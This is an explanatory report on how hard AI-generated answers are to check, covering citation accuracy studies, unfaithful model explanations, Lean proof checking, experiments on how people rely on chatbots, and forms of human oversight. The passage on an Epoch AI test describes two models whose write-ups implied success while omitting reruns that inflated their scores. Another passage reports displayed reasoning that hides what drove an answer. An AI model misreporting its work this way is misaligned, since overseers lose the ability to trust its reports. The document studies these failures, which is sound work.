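Evidence from deployed models mostly points against collapse. Collapse should damage knowledge of rare facts first, yet the top score on AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult facts, rose from 13 to 67 in about a year while AI text spread across the web. The generated text could still have done harm, because developers also changed their models, data and training methods, and the scores might have risen further with cleaner text. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of a large model on data that differed only in how much generated web text it contained, then test both on rare facts and small groups.

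## Verifiability: what makes a generated answer costly to check

Someone who receives a model's answer may need to check whether it is right, whatever data the model was trained on. Verifiability is how easily and reliably they can do that. It depends on the output and the task, so an answer is equally hard to check for two equally careful readers with the same resources, whether or not they choose to check it.

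The effort needed to check a generated answer varies enormously. A solved sudoku takes a minute to check, even if it took an hour to solve. A reader can look up the title of Kalai's dissertation in a library catalogue almost as quickly. The claim that nobody has studied a certain question is much harder to check, because one overlooked paper would refute it and a reader can't use a catalogue to confirm that no such paper exists.

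### Clues that no longer work

Readers could once judge a text's reliability partly by how well it was written. Writing ten fluent pages took days, and a writer who spent days on a report had usually looked things up. Typos and vague passages were reasons to be suspicious. These signs were never proof, since a fraud can write well too, but they are less useful for generated text because a model produces the same clean prose in a minute whether or not its claims are true.

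Specific details have also become a weaker sign that a claim has a source. A person who writes "14.3%" normally got the figure from somewhere, but a model can generate "14.3%" as easily as "about a seventh", with or without a source for either.

A human author can also say where a figure came from, and risks their reputation if they made it up. A chatbot will answer if asked where it got a figure, but that answer is more generated text, which needs checking too.

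One answer can mix claims from different sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traced the claims in chatbots' answers and found that some came from the cited pages, some came from search results that the answer didn't cite, and others matched no page the search had returned and may have come from the model's memory. All three kinds appear in the same paragraph, stated with equal confidence, so confirming some of the claims gives a reader little evidence about the rest.

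### How errors add up

Suppose each claim in a report has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. A report with 20 claims then has about a 33% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰). The table gives this chance for other cases.

| Accuracy per claim | 10 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 18% | 33% | 64% | 87% |
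| 99.5% | 5% | 10% | 22% | 39% |

For a 20-claim report to have a 95% chance of being clean, each claim would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

Real errors tend to cluster. If a model misreads one source and takes five claims from it, all five may be wrong. At the same accuracy per claim, the average stays at 0.4 errors per report, but clustering concentrates those errors in fewer reports. Errors do more damage in chains of reasoning, where one wrong step can invalidate everything that depends on it.

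The reader also can't tell from the 33% which claims to check. Checking all 20 at three minutes each takes an hour and, even with perfect checks, finds an average of 0.4 errors, or one error for every two and a half hours of work.

### When a check is worth making

A check pays for itself when

(chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a registry office opens. The answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong answer would mean a wasted 120-minute trip. Phoning the office takes ten minutes and would reveal a mistake 80% of the time. On average, the call saves 0.05 × 0.80 × 120 = 4.8 minutes, which is less than the ten it takes, so the user does better by not phoning. The call would be worth making if it took less than 4.8 minutes, if a mistake wasted more than 250 minutes, or if the chance of error were above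 about 10%.

The 5% may be an average of very different cases. Perhaps a fifth of such answers have a 21% chance of being wrong and the rest only 1%. Phoning then saves about 20 minutes for an answer of the first kind and about one minute for the second. If the model's stated confidence were accurate, the user would know which calls to make. When the model states every answer with the same confidence, the user has only the average to go on and skips even the calls worth making.

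When other people also rely on the answer, not checking it can make sense for the user but be bad for the group as a whole. If the user posts the opening hours in a neighbourhood group and 20 others make the same trip, the ten-minute call saves the user and the others about 100 minutes in total, but the user gets back only 4.8 of them.

Penalties can narrow this gap by moving some of the loss onto the person who can check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, cite *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a court sanctioned a New York attorney for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. The other way to change the result is to make checking easier, which is the purpose of citations.

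### Do the cited pages exist?

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a March 2025 test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism measured how well eight AI search tools could identify news articles. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

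When the tools couldn't answer accurately, they generally gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. The tools also made up links and cited copies of articles on other sites, and a licensing deal with a publisher did not guarantee correct citation.

Rao and colleagues later measured how often cited web addresses are fake. They classed an address as hallucinated if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy from any date. Across ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025, 3 to 13% of the cited addresses met this definition. In total, 5 to 18% didn't load, including real pages that had since gone offline.

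Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, had a combined hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for models that did a simpler search. Nearly all of that difference came from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, so long reports don't necessarily contain more fake links.

A program can test whether a page loads, so developers can nearly eliminate broken links. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line link checker and let three models use it while they answered. The share of links that definitely didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker couldn't classify another 10 to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. A much smaller model used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker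 had already flagged.

### Do they support the claim?

A reader can easily confirm that a link works, but has to read the page to check that it supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. They tested whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. An AI judge decided the second and third. The table shows five of the models.

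| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Letting the models search more reduced the share of their claims that the cited pages supported. When GPT-5.4 could use its search tools at most twice, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims. With a limit of 150 uses, they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and led to pages on the right topic, so a reader who only clicked on a few links and glanced at the pages would not have noticed the decline.

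The scoring was strict. A claim failed if the cited page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so some failures may be sentences the citation wasn't meant to support.

Audits of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, have found quite different rates of unsupported claims. One of them, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), split the summaries for trending searches into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. About 4% of all claims conflicted with the pages, and 7% didn't appear in the text that the researchers' software could retrieve, so some of those may have been supported.

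The results were much worse for health questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 of them in September 2026 and estimated in *Does the Citation Matter?* that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the summary said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

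These questions were longer and more complicated than trending searches, which may explain part of the difference. The studies also used different software to judge support. Agnoli and colleagues compared their software's results with human judgements of 100 statements, and the two matched on 81. In 16 of the 19 mismatches, the software missed support that people had found. The 56.7% figure is already corrected for such mistakes.

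Citations that support only part of a claim are probably the hardest to check. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers in three openly available models' answers to biomedical questions. According to an AI judge, 37.4% of the cited papers fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% were the wrong paper. (A second AI judge put the last figure at 10.6%.) Suppose an answer cites a paper to show that a drug halves the risk of stroke in people over 65, but the paper shows this for adults in general. A reader who skims the abstract will see that the drug halves the risk of stroke, and may not notice that the finding isn't specific to people over 65.

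Exact quotations make this check easier, since a program can confirm that the words appear in the source and the reader has only a sentence or two to compare with the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) required models to back clinical claims with verbatim quotes. For most models, the quotes at least partially supported the vast majority of claims and seldom contradicted them. Full support was much less common, often because the claim added something that wasn't in the quote.

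A claim can be false even when its source fully supports it. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health summaries against lists of points written by physicians, and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the text. A summary can accurately repeat a page that is wrong, or give correct advice and cite the wrong source. The cited page may also be AI-generated. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes an audit in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-written, though such detectors make mistakes.

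A complete check would therefore trace the claim to its citation and the citation to the passage, then assess whether the source is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, found no benchmark that covers all of these steps.

### Explanations and displayed reasoning

A reader who can't check an answer directly may ask the model to explain how it reached that answer. Many models also display their reasoning before they answer. Several experiments show that these explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not describe what actually produced the answer.

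Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining two internal calculations, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, where you add 6 and 9 and carry the 1.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its displayed reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

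Citations have the same weakness. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A citation can therefore be correctly formatted and even point to a relevant passage when the statement came from somewhere else.

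Whether an explanation describes how the model actually got its answer matters more for some tasks than others. The school method of addition shows that 36 + 59 = 95, so a reader can check that explanation without knowing how the model did the sum. But suppose a model rejects a job applicant and cites a lack of experience. The applicant may lack experience, and their dialect may still have influenced the decision. Here the reader needs to know the true cause, and a reasonable explanation can make the bias harder to find.

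### A model's report on its own work

Checking matters more on long tasks, because the user sees a summary of hours of work instead of the work itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. Neither came close, but both write-ups implied success.

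The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look good by chance. If a run's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. While working, Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

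Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, and they leave open whether the models cheated on purpose or were confused. An omission takes more work to catch than a false statement, because every sentence in the write-up can be accurate and the fault appears only in the full record of the runs.

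The models' recorded reasoning included statements that the reruns would inflate their scores, so displayed reasoning can expose a fault that the final report omits. Given the results of Chen and colleagues, though, a record with no sign of trouble is weak evidence that there was none.

Asking a model to check specific claims works better than relying on its summary. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined 38 claims by AI systems that an existing paper came close to covering a given research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of them, even though the systems were given the papers. When the systems checked the claims themselves, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones, but also 3 of the 12 correct ones. This small sample suggests that a second pass can find many errors while taking very little of the user's time, though it also rejects some correct claims.

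### What a proof checker settles

In some parts of mathematics, a program can do nearly all of the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A program called the kernel checks that each step of a Lean proof follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally verify everything they rely on.

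On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but those three did not. Lean's kernel rejects a proof broken by a sign error, but Buzzard explains that a reader still has to ask several questions about the code, beginning with whether the formal statement is the intended one.

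He gives the example of a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it. A misstatement that happened to be true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept its proof.

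An expert can spot the zero immediately, but other statements are far longer. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's carefully reviewed library. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the sporadic groups. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a garbled version would probably be false and impossible to prove.

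The code may also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code would have wrongly concluded that the code proved the conjecture.

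Then someone has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how well this can work. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it as 17 million lines of Lean, made with Claude. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several separate checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, which matters because Lean's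 kernel has had a bug in the past.

Nobody had to read the 17 million lines to know that the theorem is true. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) points out that these checks don't explain the proof, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On the same day, another mathematician released a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. AI can therefore also reduce the work of checking a proof by reading it, although finding one fault is much easier than establishing that there are none.

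Formal checking is also becoming available to more people. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results.

Most requests to a chatbot have no formal statement to check the answer against. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models scored 65% on average. Scoring them took more effort than most standard benchmarks do, because staff had to write down what counted as good work for each task and grade the results against it.

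## Reliance: how people judge generated answers

Epoch's staff graded the models' work against written criteria. Most chatbot users have no criteria or answer key, so they have to decide from the text itself whether to use an answer.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a system will probably answer well, while reliance is the act of using its answer. Someone who distrusts chatbots may still copy a paragraph from one when a deadline is close, and someone who trusts them may check every figure because an employer insists on it. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they have to record what people do with the answers.

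Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Reliance is appropriate when a person does neither. These definitions depend on whether the answer was right, so they can be harsh on someone who made a sensible choice. If generated answers about a registry office's opening hours are wrong one time in 20, a user is sensible to accept one without phoning to check, but still counts as overrelying when the hours are wrong.

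Reducing overreliance can do more harm than good if readers also reject correct answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. One reader accepts them all and acts on 10 errors. A warier reader rejects half of the wrong answers but also a fifth of the right ones, and so avoids 5 errors but loses 18 good answers. That may be a good trade when the answers are drug doses, but not when they are for a pub quiz. Several chatbot experiments use only wrong answers, so their results can't show whether readers became better at spotting errors or more suspicious of every answer.

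### Fluent and friendly answers

One proposed cause of overreliance is that readers mistake good prose for competence. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several considered the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

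Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises an experiment in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. So eloquence can raise a chatbot's rating enough to offset its errors. That comparison alone doesn't show that users missed the errors, because they might have rated an eloquent and correct chatbot higher still.

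An assistant's conversational manner may have a separate effect on how credible people find its answers. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent one question from a list to either a very conversational version or a less conversational one, and got a false answer. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

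Liao and Sundar explain this with the negative machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines can't make subjective judgements. A chatty assistant seems less like a machine, so people apply the shortcut less and trust the assistant more. The participants had only one exchange with the assistant, though, and their own health didn't depend on the answer.

Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth by giving 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. For example, when the question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the correct answer named the Champawat tigress and the wrong one named a mosquito. Participants could message the chatbot, search the web or use any other source. Some got neutral answers, and others got the same content with emojis and an opening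 of "Amazing question!"

The chatbot's warm style roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer, compared with the neutral style. The evidence is fairly weak, because the effect was not statistically significant across all answers, and warmth did not detectably change how many questions people got right. Participants also rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, so the study did not test a chatbot that people found cold.

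In contrast, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that politeness made users less susceptible to AI hallucinations in an experiment with a difficult quiz (*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*). Politeness, warmth and chattiness are different, and the experiments don't yet show which of them matter or when. Ibrahim and colleagues found that chatbots trained to be warm make more errors. If the effect of warmth on users holds up, people would also accept more of those errors.

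### Confident wording, length and argument

A chatbot's users normally see its words but not the probability the model assigned to its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared that probability with people's confidence in the answer. They showed people the question with the model's explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In the researchers' hypothetical example, the model's confidence is 46% and the reader's is 95%.

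The study had 301 participants. Some judged answers by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and others judged short trivia answers from a version of GPT-4o. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the MMLU questions. When shown the models' ordinary explanations, participants tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The models' own probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than participants' judgments did.

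The second finding is stronger. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. Someone who knows from experience that chatbots are usually right would overestimate the models' accuracy on such a set even with good judgement. But that can't explain why people were worse than the model's probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones.

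In a second experiment, the researchers had the models rewrite the explanations at three levels of confidence and three lengths. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A likely reason is that a long explanation looks like more evidence, which it might be if a person had written it.

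Looking for weak arguments may not protect readers from false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Average belief moved substantially in whichever direction the model argued, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants whose model argued for the conspiracy found it more informative and collaborative than the others did.

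Truthful arguments did have some advantages. Large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory. Those conversations also improved participants' mock social media posts, while the misleading conversations had little effect on the posts. The experiment doesn't measure everyday harm, because ordinary assistants aren't instructed to mislead, but it is evidence against the idea that people can usually recognize a false case by the quality of its arguments.

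### An answer on the screen

An available answer may change whether people ask themselves if they know enough to respond, even without a persuasive argument. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong.

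In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers and found rates of 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also used recorded answers but added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. One of these experiments showed the advice automatically instead of on request.

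| How the advice appeared | Money at stake | Declined: without AI, with AI | Right: without AI, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| On request, with payoff reminders | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| On request, with payoff reminders | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| Automatically, with payoff reminders | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
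| Automatically, with payoff reminders | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

With no money at stake, people with AI answered correctly about a third as often as people without it. The advice therefore led people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to guess wrongly when they would otherwise have said "I don't know".

They were also more confident. In the experiment that asked about confidence, the average rose from 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it when no money was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when money was at stake. People who declined to answer may have reported low confidence, which would lower the average without AI, but there were too few of them to explain the difference. Even if all of them had reported zero, the average for the rest would have been only about 36.

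Following the AI's advice cost people money. Under these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment with payoff reminders and advice on request, people with AI answered 92% of the questions, got 16% right, and lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents.

The experiments give strong evidence that people follow wrong AI advice and decline to answer far less often when they have it. They don't show that AI differs from other sources in this respect, because nobody got the same wrong answers from a friend or a web page. It's also unclear whether people trusted the AI or just copied its answer for convenience, though their increased confidence suggests they did more than copy.

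### When the AI is usually right

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI got wrong so that following its answers couldn't be a sensible way to save effort. This isolates the effect they wanted to study but leaves out what people gain from right answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question, which asked what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but were often right on the other five.

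To show roughly how much this matters, the table gives the expected results per 100 questions, based on the experiment with payoff reminders, advice on request and no money at stake. It assumes that people are equally likely to follow the AI however reliable it is, and that when the AI is right, they answer correctly 95% of the time, answer incorrectly 3% of the time and decline to answer 2% of the time.

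| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 40 | 32 |
| AI never right | 11 | 87 | 2 |
| AI right 20% of the time | 28 | 70 | 2 |
| AI right 50% of the time | 53 | 45 | 2 |
| AI right 90% of the time | 87 | 11 | 2 |

On these assumptions, people give more right answers with the AI once it is right about 20% of the time, but they don't give fewer wrong answers until it is right about 56% of the time. Between those two points, they give more right answers and more wrong ones, because they use the AI's answers where they would otherwise have said "I don't know."

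Experiments with more reliable AI mostly find that people do about as well with it as by other means. In the British study of political knowledge, people learned as much from chatbots as from internet search. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which participants had to pick the best of several options. Those who used ChatGPT visited fewer websites than those who used Google and did no worse. MIT Media Lab describes a 2026 study that also found AI effective at reducing belief in false information. The study lasted a month and, according to MIT News, used only about 50 news items.

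These averages can hide overreliance. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Si and colleagues in which people judged factual claims with help from either ChatGPT or Wikipedia passages. The ChatGPT group was faster and about equally accurate overall, but did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. A person who follows an AI that is right 90% of the time will usually be right but will still accept nearly all of its errors.

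Some people instead trust AI too little. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer. This hurt them when the answer was right about as reliably as it helped them when the answer was wrong. Yazan and colleagues also cite work by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, in which some people hesitated to accept a model's predictions even though the model was substantially more accurate than humans.

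### What people report and what they do

Most people know that chatbots make mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. They found that 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they check the output at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do.

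Some of those who didn't check said they used AI only for fun or for tasks that didn't matter. Others said they had checked at first but stopped because the answers were usually right, or that checking would defeat the purpose of saving time. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, summarised by Kelley and colleagues, knowledge workers described checking output against the sources it referred to or against independent ones, but said that time pressure limited how critically they could think.

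Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to log the pages people opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary website for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Checking varied by person rather than by question. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and participants were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

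These figures probably overstate how much people check in everyday life. Participants had a search button below every answer and knew that the extension was recording them. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, which removed some of the people who relied on it most.

Almost nobody followed the chatbot's own links, which accounted for 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. People who wanted to check an answer ran their own search instead. Counting clicks on citations would therefore miss most of the checking in this experiment.

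The survey answers and low rates of checking can both be accurate. If 75% of users check one answer in ten and the rest check none, only 7.5% of answers are checked. "Checking" can also mean very little. Only a quarter of the people who answered Kelley and colleagues' question mentioned comparing the output with another source, and some described reading it through to see whether anything seemed off. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit misses errors that are hard to notice.

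Doubt is also only the first step in catching an error. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* describes a June 2026 review that distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully, and acting on the result. Suppose 70% of readers doubt a wrong answer, half of those check it, 60% of the checks find the error, and 80% of those who find it change their plans. Then about 17% of readers would avoid the mistake, even though 70% doubted the answer.

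Checking can fail even when people make the effort. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, consulting other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy, but visiting more ordinary websites was not, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions with misleading search results. Yazan and colleagues also report that, across five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading news article as true. Kim and colleagues found that web search made people more accurate on medical questions when they had an AI's answer, but they still did worse overall than people without AI.

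### What helps readers

Warnings are the easiest aid to add, but the evidence on them is mixed. Kelley and colleagues include a warning tested by Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) among several designs that have often improved outcomes such as error detection. But in Liao and Sundar's experiment, a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect did not lower people's trust.

People also prefer an instruction to a vague warning. Kelley and colleagues asked respondents to highlight phrases they found helpful or unhelpful. "AI can make mistakes" had 1.5 likes for every dislike, while "Verify the results" had 4, though some respondents wanted to know how to verify the results quickly. These ratings don't show whether either phrase changes people's behaviour. Three of the paper's five authors work at Google, which has to write such notices.

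Buttons that let people check an answer had more effect than the icon. Liao and Sundar gave some participants an optional button that showed whether evidence backed the answer, and required others to click one before they could continue. Nearly half of the people with the optional button used it. Only those who clicked a button trusted the assistant less, and people who verified the information were less likely to accept the false claims. Sceptical people may have been more likely to click the optional button, which would explain part of its apparent effect. The required button avoids that problem. But every answer in the experiment was false, so it doesn't show whether the buttons would also have reassured people about true ones.

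Stated uncertainty could help people judge both right and wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, hedged when the model gave its answer a low probability and firm when the probability was high. With these explanations, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The benefit depends on how well the model's confidence tracks whether its answers are right.

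Putting money at stake helps somewhat. In Marcoccia and colleagues' two experiments with payoff reminders, it closed about a third of the gap in right answers between people with and without AI, but in the experiment without reminders it closed only about a tenth. When advice was on request, people with money at stake also asked for it less often, for example on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would make people decline to answer more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. Where the effect appeared, it was about the same size with and without AI. The sums were tiny, so larger ones might help more.

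Correcting false claims afterwards can also work. Costello and colleagues found that it reversed the effect of conversations that had promoted a conspiracy. But someone has to know that the person was misled. Preventing the error is easier when the operator can do it, and simply instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

Self-reported knowledge of a subject does not reliably protect people from a chatbot's errors. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they were familiar with a topic agreed with the chatbot more whether it was right or wrong, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. By contrast, participants who rated themselves as more familiar with AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong and not detectably worse when it was right. These are correlations, so they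 don't prove that a course on chatbots would have the same effect.

People who actually know the answer can test the chatbot. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied discussions on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. Some users compared ChatGPT's answers with other chatbots, searches or books, and others noticed that it contradicted itself when they rephrased a question. One user who relied on it for a start-up proposed deliberately flawed business ideas, and it supported every one. That user could recognise the flattery because they already knew the ideas were bad.

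## Human oversight: what a reviewer can and cannot catch

The user who fed ChatGPT bad business ideas chose to test it, but hospitals, courts and companies usually assign a particular person to check AI outputs. Human oversight means arrangements that let a person review, correct, override or stop an AI system. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, the people who oversee high-risk systems under European law will have to detect errors, discriminatory outcomes and other outputs that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. This is difficult for someone who reads one output at a time.

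### Forms of oversight

Suppose a clinic uses a model to draft 1,000 replies a week to patients' questions, and 20 of the drafts contain a harmful error. The clinic could oversee the model in several ways:

- Approving each output. A nurse reads every draft before it goes out. This can stop an error before the patient sees it, but at three minutes a draft it takes 50 hours a week.
- Reviewing samples. The nurse reads 100 randomly chosen replies after the clinic has sent them. A nurse who recognises 60% of the errors they read will find 1.2 of the 20 on average, with about a 71% chance of finding at least one. The clinic will probably learn that it has a problem, but too late for those 20 patients.
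- Monitoring statistics. Software counts, for example, how often replies to older and younger patients recommend seeing a doctor. This can reveal a gap of a few percentage points that no single reply shows, but it can't identify the wrong replies.
- Stopping the system. Someone switches the model off or goes back to an earlier version. This limits the damage only once somebody has noticed it. The faulty version of Grok ran for 16 hours.

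A rule that simply demands "a human in the loop" doesn't say which of these an organisation has to do.

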